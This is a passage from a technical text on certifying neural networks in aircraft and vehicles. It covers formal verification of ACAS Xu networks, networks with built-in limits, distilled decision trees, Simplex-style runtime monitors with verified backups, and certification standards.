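The best-studied example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It issues one of five advisories: clear of conflict, or a weak (1.5 degrees per second) or strong (3 degrees per second) turn to the left or right. The choice depends on seven quantities: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), the angle to it, its heading, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they are no longer safely separated in height, and the previous advisory.

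*Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) explains how the designers produced the advice without machine learning. They divided possible encounters into a grid of states and used dynamic programming to score every advisory in every state, aiming to avoid collisions while minimising disruptive alerts. In flight, the system finds the nearest state in the resulting table and chooses the advisory with the best score.

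The original table took up hundreds of gigabytes. Removing states in areas where the scores change smoothly cut it by a factor of 180, but the remaining 120 million states still needed over 2 GB. Older certified avionics could hold perhaps 120 MB. Newer hardware has more memory, but certifying it is slow and expensive.

Julian and colleagues therefore trained a network to imitate the table. The two best advisories in a state often have nearly equal scores, so a tiny error can change the advice. With an ordinary measure of error, the network reproduced only 72% to 74% of the table's turn advisories. The team then penalised errors more heavily if they made the best advisory look worse or another look better, and the figure rose to between 90% and 94%. The network needed only 2.4 MB. In millions of simulated encounters it did better than the table on most measures of safety and efficiency, apparently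 because it smoothed the jumps between grid points.

To reduce running time, developers later replaced the single network with 45 smaller ones, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time to loss of vertical separation. Each network has five inputs and 300 ReLU neurons in six layers.

### Ten properties and the Reluplex solver

Until 2017, proof tools could handle only networks with perhaps 20 neurons in a single hidden layer. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, verified properties of the larger ACAS Xu networks. They first tried general-purpose solvers on eight simple problems about two of the networks. Z3, one of the solvers that GNATprove uses for SPARK, solved none within four hours, while Reluplex solved all eight in less than two minutes each.

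Reluplex searches for an input that would violate the property. It builds on the simplex method, a standard algorithm for finding values that satisfy a set of linear equations and inequalities. Each neuron has two variables, one for its value before max(0, x) and one for its value after. The solver lets these values break the max(0, x) relation temporarily and repairs them one neuron at a time. It splits a neuron into active and inactive cases only after repairing it five times. If it exhausts every case without finding a violating input, the property holds.

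With 300 neurons, a naive search could require checking 2³⁰⁰ cases. In practice, the team often had to split only about 10% of the neurons before the bounds settled the rest. The table below groups the ten properties they checked.

| Property | Networks | Result | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: for a distant, much slower intruder, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a limit | 45 | Proved for 41, ran out of time on 4 | 110 |
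| 2: in similar conditions, "clear of conflict" is never the worst-scoring advisory | 36 | Proved for 1, false for 35 | 23 |
| 3 and 4: with an intruder directly ahead, the advice is never "clear of conflict" | 42 each | Proved for all | 11 |
| 5, 6, 9 and 10: the advice is consistent within a particular region | 1 each | Proved | 89 |
| 7: with a large vertical separation, the advice is never a strong turn | 1 | Ran out of time | – |
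| 8: with a large vertical separation and "weak left" before, the advice is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | False | 11 |

The developers decided that the violations of property 2 were acceptable, because the networks have a strong bias towards repeating their previous advice. The violation of property 8 came from a real disagreement between the network and the table, which had also appeared in simulations, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

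Katz and colleagues also proved some cases of local robustness, which means that small changes to one given input don't change the advice. They used floating-point arithmetic for speed and acknowledged that soundness was therefore not guaranteed.

Verifying the ACAS Xu networks has since become routine. MathWorks' *Verify and Deploy Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS) Xu Neural Networks* shows users of a commercial toolbox how to verify all 45. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), describes an annual competition that tests newer tools on much harder problems, under common rules and on the same hardware.

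Each of the ten properties concerns a single advisory, but a collision results from a series of advisories and the aircraft's movements between them. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, examined whole encounters by working backwards. They started from every position in which the aircraft are dangerously close, calculated where the aircraft could have been one second earlier, and ran the networks to see which of those earlier positions would have produced the advisory that led there. They rounded positions to a grid to keep the number finite. If a path led back to a point where the aircraft were still out of range of each other, the system had failed to prevent that collision.

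Bak and Tran made the grid finer until they found collisions that also occur with the original networks, without any rounding. These happen even with perfect sensors, a drone that responds instantly and an intruder that flies in a straight line. When they narrowed the drone's range of speeds, they could prove that a version with rounded inputs was safe.

### Networks only where they match the table

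Damour and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*, argue that proving the ten properties is not enough for certification and that the properties have no explicit link to the standard for the system. The table is part of that standard, so they used it as the specification and designed a hybrid that uses the networks only where a tool has proved that they agree with the table.

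They divided the inputs into boxes whose corners are neighbouring points in the table. For each box, they tried to prove that the network always gives advice that the table gives at one or more of the corners. In 87% of the boxes, the table gives the same advice at every corner, so a proof there means the network and the table agree exactly. In the others, the boundary between two kinds of advice runs through the box, and either is acceptable.

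DeepPoly, a fast tool that uses linear bounds and doesn't split cases, was run first. It took about 15 minutes and left some boxes undecided, mainly where the scores for different advisories were close. Two exact solvers, Reluplex and Planet, then took between 48 and 63 hours to work through the undecided boxes. Wherever the proof failed, the designers kept the relevant part of the table as a "safety net". In flight, a small conventional component determines which box the aircraft is in and uses either the network or the stored table.

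The trial covered only 304,000 boxes because it fixed the speed of each aircraft and assumed that both were at the same height. Allowing the speeds to vary would multiply the number by 121, to about 37 million. At the same rate per box, the exact solvers would need at least eight months on similar hardware, although many computers could share the work. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) takes up the idea again with two open-source networks, one for horizontal and one for vertical avoidance.

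### Why ACAS Xu is a favourable case

The hybrid design depends on a complete reference. The table defines the right answer for every state in the grid, so "the network agrees with the table" is a precise statement about every input. The developers of the helicopter weight estimator had no such reference, and nobody has a table that gives the correct label for every possible photograph.

ACAS Xu also has only five inputs, few enough that an engineer can divide the whole input space into boxes and check them all. The engineer can even avoid reasoning about the network's layers by rounding each input to a fixed set of values and running the network on every combination. With 40 values per input, five inputs give about 100 million combinations. Running them all takes less than three minutes at 1.6 microseconds each, roughly the average for these networks on a desktop computer. Ten inputs at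 the same speed would take more than 500 years. Bak and Tran point out that this check works for any type or size of network, because it restricts the inputs and not the model.

A complete reference also weakens the case for machine learning, because a developer can compress the table by other means. Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026), in *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, did this with diagrams that test the input one bit at a time and store any repeated sequence of tests only once. Neighbouring states usually have the same advice, so many sequences repeat. The diagrams give the same advice as the table for every state, which the team confirmed by running the generated C code on every entry.

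| | Table | Networks | Diagrams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory for one previous advisory | 944 MB | 0.5 MB | 1.8 to 2.8 MB |
| Agreement with the table where a turn is needed | 100% | 57% to 70% | 100% |
| Average time on a desktop computer | 123 µs | 1.6 µs | 0.5 µs |
| Longest measured time | 7,964 µs | 3,010 µs | 2,640 µs |

The agreement figures come from five of the 45 networks. These five matched the table on 92% to 99% of the states that need no action. The great majority of states need no action, so an overall average would hide the poorer agreement on the rest. The comparison may be somewhat unfair to the networks, because they may have learned from a different version of the table. Boniol and colleagues used tables with about 90 million states for each previous advisory, while Julian and colleagues had 120 million states in total.

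The diagrams also make properties easy to check. A tool builds a diagram of the states where a property applies and the advice breaks it, then tests whether that diagram is empty. The table satisfies property 8, which confirms that the network introduced the violation Reluplex found. But the table itself violates some of the other properties. Its failures on properties 1 and 2 are hard to interpret, because those properties concern scores and the diagrams store only the final advice. The failure on property 5 is clearer. That property requires a strong right turn when an intruder is near and approaching from the left, and Katz and colleagues proved it for one network. The table breaks it in some states where the previous advice was a right turn, so either the property or the table must be wrong there, and no proof tool can determine which.

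The missing scores also limit a system built on these diagrams to one intruder at a time, because ACAS Xu handles several by combining the scores for each one before it chooses. Networks do provide scores, but Cofer concedes that machine learning isn't necessary for functions of this kind and mainly saves memory or computing time. Engineers often already have an alternative for the functions that are easiest to prove.

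### Networks with limits built in

ACAS Xu's developers trained ordinary networks and then tried to prove properties of them. A stricter approach is to choose a network design that guarantees a useful property whatever weights training produces, much as SPARK's ban on pointers rules out many kinds of aliasing whatever code the programmer writes.

One such property is a limit on how fast the output can change. A function f has a Lipschitz constant of L if, for any two inputs x and x′,

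|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L × (distance between x and x′)

A network's Lipschitz constant is at most the product of its layers' constants. The function max(0, x) never increases the distance between two inputs, so this bound depends only on the weights. If a design forces every layer to have a constant of 1 or less, the whole network's constant is also 1 or less.

Local robustness then takes almost no work to prove. Suppose a network with L = 1 for each score gives its best answer 0.9 and the next best 0.3, a lead of 0.6. Moving the input by less than 0.3 can lower the first score and raise the second by less than 0.3 each, so the answer can't change. The proof requires one run of the network and a subtraction. Reluplex needed about four hours to prove a similar result for one of its test points on an ACAS Xu network.

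A Lipschitz constant also makes tests more informative. If a network has one input and L = 2, and engineers test it at intervals of 0.01, every untested input is within 0.005 of a tested one, so its output differs from a tested output by at most 0.01. As with rounding, testing at fixed intervals becomes impractical with many inputs, because each added input multiplies the number of test points. Cofer lists a related analysis, which uses the network's gradients to bound its outputs between training points.

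If the design doesn't limit each layer, the product can be a poor estimate. In the two-neuron example, the first layer can double a distance and the second can multiply it by √2, so the product is about 2.8, while the true constant is about 1.4. Multiplying the two factors means assuming that the worst cases in both layers coincide, the same kind of error that produced the interval bound of 2. Even an exact constant shows only that the output changes gradually, not that it is correct, since a network that always returns the same wrong answer has a Lipschitz constant of zero.

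A monotone network guarantees that raising an input never lowers the output. An engineer might require that a higher speed on landing never shortens the estimated braking distance. The simplest way to ensure this is to forbid negative weights. A rise in an input then can't lower any weighted sum. Applying max(0, x) preserves this property, so the output can't fall either.

If a network is monotone in all its inputs, an engineer can find its exact range over a box by running it twice, without case splitting. The lowest output occurs when every input is at its minimum, and the highest when every input is at its maximum.

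A ReLU network without negative weights can only curve upwards, so it can't represent a quantity that rises and then levels off. One alternative allows weights of either sign but limits the network's Lipschitz constant, L. If the network's output f(x) changes by at most L for each unit of x, then f(x) + L × x can never fall as x rises, because L × x rises at least as fast as f(x) can fall.

Engineers can also train an ordinary network and check afterwards whether it is monotonic. Ducoffe, Gabreau and colleagues (2024), in *Certification of avionic software based on machine learning*, did this for a network that estimates braking distance, using a method that refines its analysis as needed. This approach lets developers use any architecture, but if the check fails, they have to retrain the network or restrict where it operates.

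### The ForMuLA study of a wear estimator

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and Collins Aerospace have investigated how such checks could contribute to certification. *IPC Project ForMuLA* (2023) summarises their results. Their example was a network that estimates how much longer a mechanical bearing in an aircraft will last. Maintenance staff on the ground use the estimate, so an error has less immediate consequences than an error in a system used in flight.

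This network has no reference table because nobody knows the exact remaining life of a bearing in service, but its engineers could still state how a reasonable estimate should behave. *Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment* (Kirov, Rollini and colleagues, 2023) expresses two of these expectations mathematically. Stability means that small disturbances in the input should cause only small changes in the estimate. Monotonicity roughly means that if a measured sign of wear worsens over a window of time, the predicted life shouldn't increase.

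A deep convolutional network with a whole window of measurements as its input was too complex for the team to check these properties everywhere, so they checked them around each point in the test data. They used abstract interpretation, which includes the bound propagation described above, to try to prove the properties in each neighbourhood. They also ran simulations to search for violations.

The proofs therefore cover many small regions but not the space between them. Kirov and colleagues left it to later work to provide evidence that such local results represent the global property and to set any limits on the error. These local proofs give a weaker guarantee than a SPARK proof, which covers every input that satisfies the precondition, but a stronger one than the tests alone, because each proved region contains infinitely many inputs.

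EASA concluded that formal methods can help assess stability, robustness and intended behaviour for some of the objectives in its machine-learning guidance, and that the main challenge is scalability. It then used ForMuLA's findings in a larger research project, MLEAP, whose three test cases included drone collision avoidance by ACAS Xu.

### Trees and distilled programs

A decision tree makes a series of comparisons, such as whether a distance is greater than 800 metres, and each path ends in a leaf that contains an answer. Each leaf therefore corresponds to a box of inputs, and a tool can check a property by examining every leaf whose box overlaps the precondition. A tree with at most ten comparisons on any path has at most 1,024 leaves, so even a simple tool can finish almost instantly.

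Engineers can also write a small tree in SPARK. Using the earlier type `Reading`, for whole numbers from 0 to 1,000, a tree with three leaves might look like this:

```ada
type Advice is (Clear, Turn);

function Advise (Distance, Speed : Reading) return Advice is
  (if Distance > 800 then Clear
   elsif Speed < 50 then Clear
   else Turn)
with Post => (if Distance > 900 then Advise'Result = Clear);
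```

A reading above 900 is also above 800, so the postcondition follows from the first comparison, and GNATprove can prove it without a special theory of machine learning. Structural coverage also becomes useful again, because each branch represents a decision. If the tests derived from the requirements never reach a branch, a reviewer has a specific line to question.

Many practical models are ensembles, which add up the outputs of many trees and are harder to check than a single tree. A hundred trees with eight leaves each have up to 8¹⁰⁰ combinations of leaves, although most of these combinations can't be reached by any input. A tool can quickly calculate an upper bound by adding the highest output of each tree, but this raises false alarms for the same reason as interval bounds do. It ignores the possibility that no single input produces the highest output in every tree.

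A further restriction can remove this difficulty for local robustness. Whenever two trees compare the same input with a threshold, their thresholds must be more than 2r apart. Then, if no input can change by more than r, a change in one input can affect the comparisons in at most one tree. The worst case for each tree no longer depends on the others, so a tool can check the trees separately and add the results to get an exact total. Like SPARK's ban on aliasing, this restriction removes the interaction that made separate analysis impossible.

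Trees trained directly on data may be too inaccurate for the job. For ACAS Xu, Julian and colleagues found that trees of up to 100 MB got more than 6% of the advice wrong. Distillation offers another route for controllers. Developers first train a neural network by reinforcement learning, in which it learns from rewards, and then train a tree to imitate it. VIPER, an algorithm that Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama published in 2018, does this in a loop:

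1. Run the current controller and record the situations it gets into.
2. Ask the neural network what it would do in each one.
3. Give more weight to situations in which a wrong action would be costly.
4. Train a new tree on all the examples collected so far, and repeat.
5. Keep the tree that performs best.

The first step matters because a tree that copies the network imperfectly will get into situations that the network would have avoided, and it needs examples of how to recover. The third step makes the best use of a small tree, since in many situations several actions are equally good. The VIPER paper proves that one of its trees never loses a toy version of the video game Pong, and that another keeps a pole balanced on a moving cart.

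Only the tree goes into the finished product. The neural network is a development aid, so nobody has to prove anything about it, and its size doesn't matter. Other methods produce a short program or formula instead of a tree, and engineers can analyze these the same way.

All these forms need inputs that are individually meaningful. A comparison such as "distance greater than 800 metres" is easy to relate to a requirement. Comparing one pixel's brightness with a threshold gives almost no indication of whether the camera is pointing at a runway, and a tree that recognised runways from pixels would need too many comparisons for anyone to review. A developer could apply the tree to quantities that a vision network extracts from the image, such as the distance to the runway, but any proof would then depend on the network being right.

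## View three: certify a monitor around an unrestricted model

A network that finds a runway in camera images has far too many inputs for the proofs that the second view requires. Engineers who take the third view would let developers use such a network without restricting its design or proving anything about it. They would instead verify a much smaller component that monitors the running system and takes control before the system becomes dangerous. According to *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), this is meant to limit the learned controller's authority, not to make the controller verifiable.

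### The Simplex architecture

*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the idea with two sorting programs. Engineers have proved only the slower one correct. They can still use the faster one if verified code allows it to rearrange the items but not to add, change or delete any. When it finishes, a verified check goes through the list once to see whether it is in order. If the check fails or the faster program takes too long, the slower program sorts the list. The result is therefore always correct, and the method is practical because checking an order is much easier than producing one.

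Control commands are harder to check, since there may be no way to tell whether a particular steering command is correct. The Simplex architecture, which dates from the 1990s, instead checks whether a command leaves the system in a state from which a simple, trusted controller could still recover, and rejects the command if it doesn't. *Certified Control* (Jackson, Richmond and colleagues, 2021) describes a safe region, which excludes all accidents, and a smaller recovery region inside it, which contains the states from which the trusted controller can always keep the system safe. Control switches to the trusted controller at the boundary of the recovery region.

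Aviation already uses similar arrangements for conventional software. The Boeing 777 has a sophisticated main controller and a second one based on the much older control laws of the 747. Sha also describes a flight guidance system that meets only Level C, because of its complexity, but steers an autopilot certified to Level A.

This approach is attractive for machine learning because the evidence concerns the monitor and the backup, so a network with a billion weights needs no more proof than one with a thousand. Engineers have to define danger, such as a wheel leaving the taxiway, but not the right output for every image. Developers can retrain the model without repeating the proofs. It also offers a substitute for structural coverage as a safeguard against unintended behaviour. Cofer (2020), in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, accepts that a network may still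 behave unexpectedly, but argues that this won't affect safety if the architecture around it limits the system to safe behaviour.

### The parts of a run-time assurance system

The standards body ASTM turned this idea into a standard for unmanned aircraft, F3269, in 2017 and revised it in 2021. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021) calls the unverified part the "complex function", which can be a neural network, a commercial product or even a person. The system works as follows:

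1. The complex function produces an output, such as a steering command.
2. An input manager checks the data that the other parts will use. It rejects impossible values, such as a compass heading of 400 degrees, and compares independent measurements with each other.
3. A safety monitor compares the aircraft's behaviour, the complex function's output or both with a trigger threshold.
4. If the behaviour or output passes the threshold, the monitor selects a recovery function, which is a verified backup.
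5. A switch passes on the output of the selected function and no other.
6. The monitor may return control to the complex function once its behaviour is acceptable again.

The trigger threshold lies inside a second set of limits, the predefined bounds, which the system must never cross. The space between the two gives the recovery function room to work. The standard's main example is an automatic system on US Air Force F-16s that takes control from the pilot, who is the complex function in this case, when the aircraft is about to hit the ground, then hands it back.

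Designers also have to calculate where the protection applies. They find the set of conditions in which at least one monitor can detect misbehaviour, D_M, and the set in which at least one recovery function can keep the aircraft safe, D_R. The system's coverage is the overlap:

D = D_M ∩ D_R

If a monitor works at speeds up to 25 m/s but engineers have verified the backup only up to 20 m/s, the system may operate only up to 20 m/s.

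The monitor and backup need strong evidence. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, who helped to revise the standard, explain in *ASTM F3269* that if a function requires Level A, every component that bounds it must also meet Level A. A recovery function can perform less well than the model, but it must be safe wherever the model operates.

The quality of the model still matters. Suppose it gives a dangerous command once in 100 hours, and the protection fails on one such occasion in 10,000, perhaps because of a faulty sensor. Accidents then happen about once in a million hours, a thousand times the rate allowed for a catastrophic failure. ASTM advises designers not to use run-time assurance to make up for a poorly designed complex function.

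### Leaving enough time to recover

ASTM requires designers to account for all the time from a sensor reading to the end of the recovery. Suppose that a car is travelling at v = 20 m/s (72 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle and can brake at a = 5 m/s². The delay t before the brakes take effect has three parts:

- up to 0.5 seconds until the next reading, if the sensor scans twice a second
- 0.1 seconds to process the reading
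- 0.2 seconds to switch controllers and apply the brakes

The car needs a distance of

d = v × t + v² / (2a) = 20 × 0.8 + 400 / 10 = 56 m

If the designer ignored the delay, the threshold would be 40 m. The car would cover 16 m of that before braking and would hit the obstacle at roughly 45 km/h.

Even 56 m is too short, because the formula assumes the car holds its speed during the delay. Nobody has verified the model, so a designer has to assume it gives the worst possible command until the backup takes over. If the car can accelerate at 2 m/s², it reaches 21.6 m/s before braking starts and needs about 63 m.

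The calculation also depends on the road. On ice that allows braking at only 1 m/s², the car needs 216 m to stop even if it doesn't accelerate. The monitor must therefore either measure the road's grip or assume the worst case, which would make it intervene far too early on a dry day. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) points out that engineers have to design the switching rule separately for each system.

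### Monitors as ordinary software

People write the monitor, the switch and usually the backup as conventional code, so SPARK and Ravenscar apply to them directly. In SPARK, the first version of the braking rule could look like this, with distances in tenths of a metre:

```ada
subtype Distance is Integer range 0 .. 5_000;
subtype Velocity is Integer range 0 .. 500;

function Must_Brake (Gap : Distance; Speed : Velocity)
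  return Boolean is
  (100 * Gap <= 80 * Speed + Speed * Speed);
```

This is the formula for d with both sides multiplied by 100 to avoid integer division, which would round down and make the stopping distance slightly too short. No value in the expression can exceed 500,000, so GNATprove can easily prove that nothing overflows.

Sha says engineers must verify that faults in the complex component can't corrupt the simple one, that the simple one runs on time, and that it works correctly despite the faults the design allows for. Ravenscar's response-time analysis addresses the second property. In the braking example, it would help establish that processing takes no more than 0.1 seconds. SPARK helps with the third property but only partly with the first, since a proof about the monitor's code doesn't stop a faulty program elsewhere from overwriting the monitor's memory. Preventing that requires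 the hardware or operating system to keep the programs separate.

No published project seems to have combined all of this around a learned model, though several come close. *Development and Verification of a Flight Stack for a High-Altitude Glider* describes flight software in SPARK, but not a monitor for a learned component. Dutle, Muñoz and Crespo (2024), at NASA, worked on formally verifying the Simplex pattern. *Monitoring Unmanned Aircraft*, by Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues, describes adding a monitor for hazards and system faults to electric aircraft from the German manufacturer Volocopter.

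NASA has also flown monitors on drones at its Langley centre. They warned before dangerous changes of mode, such as a switch to autopilot without a GPS signal. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (2026) describes the evidence that they were safe to fly. A tool proved that the generated C code was correct, while randomised tests and measurements supported the claims that the monitors used limited time and memory and wouldn't crash. A SPARK proof could give stronger evidence than tests that a monitor won't crash from a run-time error.

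In *Safe-ROS*, Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis (2025) built a separate safety function for a robot that inspects nuclear sites. It must stop the robot if an obstacle comes within 5 cm. They verified its decisions with a model checker, which explores every possible behaviour of a program. They verified its connection to the robot with Dafny, a language for verified programs, which they compare to SPARK. The robot's normal controller used conventional navigation software, not a learned model. At 0.5 m/s, a robot covers 5 cm in a tenth of a second, so proving that the safety function always decides to stop doesn't show that the robot will stop in time.

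### A taxiing aircraft with a badly trained network

The best-known aviation demonstration with a learned component is the taxiing system that Cofer presented in 2020. Collins Aerospace and its partners developed it under Assured Autonomy, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA. A neural network used camera images to estimate how far the aircraft was from the centreline, and a controller used the estimate to steer. The aircraft had to stay on the runway or taxiway without stopping unnecessarily.

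Three monitors estimated the same distance without the network:

- The GPS monitor added up velocity measurements and was the preferred source.
- The vision monitor used conventional edge and pattern detection to find the centreline. It took over if GPS was unavailable or less accurate, and could also correct the GPS estimate.
- The inertial monitor added up acceleration measurements, starting from the best earlier estimate. It was used only when both of the others were unavailable.

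A selector chose the estimate with the highest confidence. The contingency manager used that estimate to predict where the aircraft would be if it stopped, and commanded normal speed, slow speed or a halt. Slowing down shortened the stopping distance and gave the network time to improve its estimate, which avoided some unnecessary stops. The team generated both components from formal specifications, with proofs that they were correct.

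To simulate a defect, the team trained one network only on morning images and ran it at 4 p.m., and trained another only on afternoon images and ran it at noon. In the demonstrations, the monitors intervened to keep the aircraft safe. Cofer gives no counts of runs, missed dangers or unnecessary stops, so the results show that the design can work but not how reliably.

Taxiing suits a monitor well because GPS and inertial sensors can measure the danger as a distance, without interpreting an image, and an aircraft on the ground can simply stop. But Cofer himself asks whether engineers can always define monitors and backups that are easier to verify than the network.

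### When the monitor has to recognise what it sees

For cars, much of the danger comes from objects that no map or GPS receiver can show. One solution is LiDAR, which measures distances with laser pulses. A simple algorithm can use those distances to detect that something is in the way without identifying it. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, including Sha, 2026) uses such an algorithm with a known guarantee. It detects any obstacle at distance x that is at least kx + b high, where k and b depend on the sensor and the algorithm. If k were 0.01 and b were 0.1 m, it would detect everything at least half a metre tall within 40 m. With the braking figures above, the car could then travel at up to 16.4 m/s and still stop in time, if it held its speed during the delay.

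Bansal and colleagues tested this in simulation by making a learned driving system miss a parked obstacle. When the obstacle was in the car's lane, the driving system alone hit it in all ten runs. With the monitor, there were no collisions.

But when the obstacle was in the next lane, the monitor often braked unnecessarily. The driving system alone completed every run safely, while the monitored car completed only 10% of them. The team then gave the monitor the driving system's own estimate of the lane boundaries, so that it eased off the throttle instead of braking for obstacles in the next lane. The monitored car then completed 70% of the runs, still without collisions.

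This improvement relies on a learned component inside the safety function. Bansal and colleagues prove that the improvement preserves the guarantee against missed obstacles as long as lane detection is correct and obstacle detection doesn't depend on it. They argue that a car needs correct lane detection anyway. But both functions use the same sensors and belong to the same network, so a single cause, such as bad weather, could make both fail. The guarantee doesn't cover that case, and relying on lane detection can then make an accident more likely than with the plain monitor. The guarantee also requires that sensors never fail and that obstacles are either stationary or moving away.

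Jackson and colleagues argue that the problem is general. A monitor should be simple enough to verify, intervene only when necessary, and prevent accidents in a wide range of normal conditions. They doubt that a conventional monitor for cars can meet all three requirements. Snowflakes, for example, reflect LiDAR pulses. If the monitor brakes when 10% of the pulses return from nearby, snow will stop the car on an empty road, and the car may still hit a motorcycle that blocks less than 10% of the view. If the limit is 90%, the monitor will miss much larger obstacles. Software that can tell snow from a motorcycle solves both problems, but may be too complex to verify.

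Jackson and colleagues propose having the main system supply the evidence. It selects LiDAR points that show a clear path and sends them to the monitor with the proposed action. The sensor signs its readings cryptographically, so the main system can't invent them. The monitor only has to check that the points are genuine and dense enough to rule out an obstacle above a certain size. As in Sha's sorting example, the verified program's check is easy because the unverified program does the difficult search. Jackson and colleagues tried this on a model race car and formally verified the LiDAR check. They also designed a similar check for lane-following with camera images, but had not formally verified it.

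### Detectors for unfamiliar inputs

If no independent sensor can measure the danger, a monitor can check whether the model is likely to be right. An out-of-distribution detector rejects inputs that differ too much from the training data. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, measured how well this works for a network that finds runways in images, along with two other kinds of monitor:

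- An operating-domain monitor checked whether the aircraft's position and angles were within the limits for a normal landing approach.
- The out-of-distribution detector measured each image's brightness, saturation, edges and entropy (roughly, how varied it is). It rejected the image if any of these was extreme by the standards of the training images.
- A model-scope monitor compared values inside the network with those from detections that had been correct in training.

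The test used 2,212 synthetic images of runways that the network had not seen in training. The last column below is the share of accepted images on which the network was wrong, calculated from the other columns.

| Monitors | Errors caught (% of all images) | Errors missed (%) | Correct results rejected (%) | Error rate among accepted images (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20.2 | 0 | 20.2 |
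| Operating domain | 4.6 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 19.6 |
| Out-of-distribution | 4.1 | 16.1 | 15.0 | 19.9 |
| Model scope | 4.0 | 16.2 | 6.6 | 18.1 |
| All three | 9.7 | 10.5 | 31.1 | 17.7 |

The three monitors together caught almost half the errors, but mostly because they rejected 41% of the images. The out-of-distribution detector was hardly better than rejecting images at random. Of the network's answers that passed all three monitors, more than one in six were still wrong.

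The detector did much better on images the team had deliberately corrupted, which are the kind it is meant for. With medium or heavy noise it caught every error, but only by rejecting every image. It was weaker against moderate frosted-glass blur, where the network misclassified 38.6% of all images and the detector caught errors on only 6% of all images.

These figures come from a small network, a strict definition of error and a deliberately simple detector, so other designs may do better. Even so, Dario and colleagues conclude that such monitors reject too many good results to be used in safety-critical systems. Engineers could write this detector in SPARK and prove that it measures brightness correctly, but the proof wouldn't show that brightness predicts the network's mistakes. Cofer's team gave a similar detector the more limited job of helping to decide when the aircraft could resume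 normal taxiing after an intervention, while the other monitors estimated the aircraft's position independently.

### Safe fallbacks and false alarms

A monitor also needs something safe to switch to. A taxiing aircraft can halt and a drone with several rotors may be able to hover, but an aeroplane in flight has to keep moving, so its backup must be able to fly and land it. The Boeing 777 has a second complete controller for this purpose, which was practical because engineers already knew how to write one. If only a learned model can do the job, there may be no conventional backup. During take-off, the safe options also change within seconds, because an aircraft going too fast to stop before the end of the runway has to take off.

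Even a safe fallback is of little use if the system switches to it too often. A monitor that makes ten checks a second and gives a false alarm once in 100,000 checks will intervene unnecessarily about once every three hours. ASTM tells designers to set an acceptable rate of false alarms and to prevent rapid switching back and forth. In the braking example, the backup could take over at 63 m and return control only when the gap had grown to 80 m.

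Another way to avoid unnecessary stops is to let the model try again. In a separate simulation by Bansal and colleagues, the monitor told a planning program where the obstacle was instead of braking at once, and the car completed 29 of 39 runs. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) extends the checks beyond collisions to whether a command would still let the vehicle reach its checkpoints within its remaining budget.

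Designers can also narrow the system's operating conditions. On a motorway with separate carriageways, Bansal and colleagues' assumption about obstacles excludes less of the normal traffic than it would in a city. At a nuclear site, engineers can map the building and keep the robot slow. A lower speed helps in every case because braking distance increases with the square of speed. At 10 m/s instead of 20, the car in the braking example needs 18 m to stop instead of 56, so its monitor can ignore many more of the distant objects, but every journey takes twice as long.

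## View four: restrict training and use, and certify on process and tests

Slower speeds and simpler surroundings help the model as well as its monitor. A network used only in conditions like those in its training data is less likely to be wrong, and tests in those conditions better predict how it will behave. Engineers who take the fourth view would restrict how people train a model and where they use it, then certify it on evidence about its data, development and test results. Aviation regulators in Europe and the United States are both taking this approach.

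Supporters start from the functions that the other views can't cover, such as recognising runways in images when a monitor would have no independent sensor or conventional backup to rely on. An authority can still limit what a network does, require careful work with the data, and demand tests on examples that weren't used in training. It can begin with functions whose failure would do little harm and relax the limits as experience grows. Authorities have certified conventional software largely on process and tests for decades, with a good safety record.

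### Older advice against AI

General safety standards used to give developers little support for using learned functions. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508-3 rates techniques at each of its four integrity levels, and from level 2 upwards it marks artificial intelligence for fault correction as "not recommended". Developers who use such a technique anyway have to justify it. The entry covers only AI that predicts or corrects faults in a running system, but the standard doesn't recommend learned functions anywhere else.

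ISO and IEC took a more flexible approach in their 2024 technical report TR 5469, which sorts AI by technology class and by usage level. Class I technology is simple enough for existing safety standards. For Class II, those standards are not enough, but engineers can identify the properties that the technology needs and methods for achieving them. For Class III, nobody knows of suitable methods. The usage levels describe the AI's role:

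| Usage level | Role of the AI | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Works inside a safety-related system and can make decisions automatically | A network that steers around obstacles |
| A2 | Works inside a safety-related system but can't make its decisions | A network that diagnoses sensor faults |
| B1, B2 | Helps only to develop the system, which can (B1) or can't (B2) make decisions automatically | The network that a decision tree learns to imitate |
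| C | Is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly | A controller whose errors make a protection system act more often |
| D | Can't affect the safety function, because designers have kept the two apart | Passenger entertainment |

A small decision tree might belong in Class I, and most trained networks would be in Class II at best. For a Class III model, the report recommends at most good separation at level D, but offers no way to make the model acceptable at level A1. As a technical report, it can inform developers but can't set requirements. Its planned successor, the technical specification TS 22440, is meant to set them.

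### The gap between requirements and weights

In 2019 two standards bodies, SAE International in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe, formed a joint committee on AI in aviation, known as G-34 at SAE and WG-114 at EUROCAE. In 2021 the committee published a "statement of concerns" about the existing standards. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the FAA, summarises the main concern. Training produces the detailed design of a learned function, and people can't directly understand that design or trace it to what the function is for, as they can with source code.

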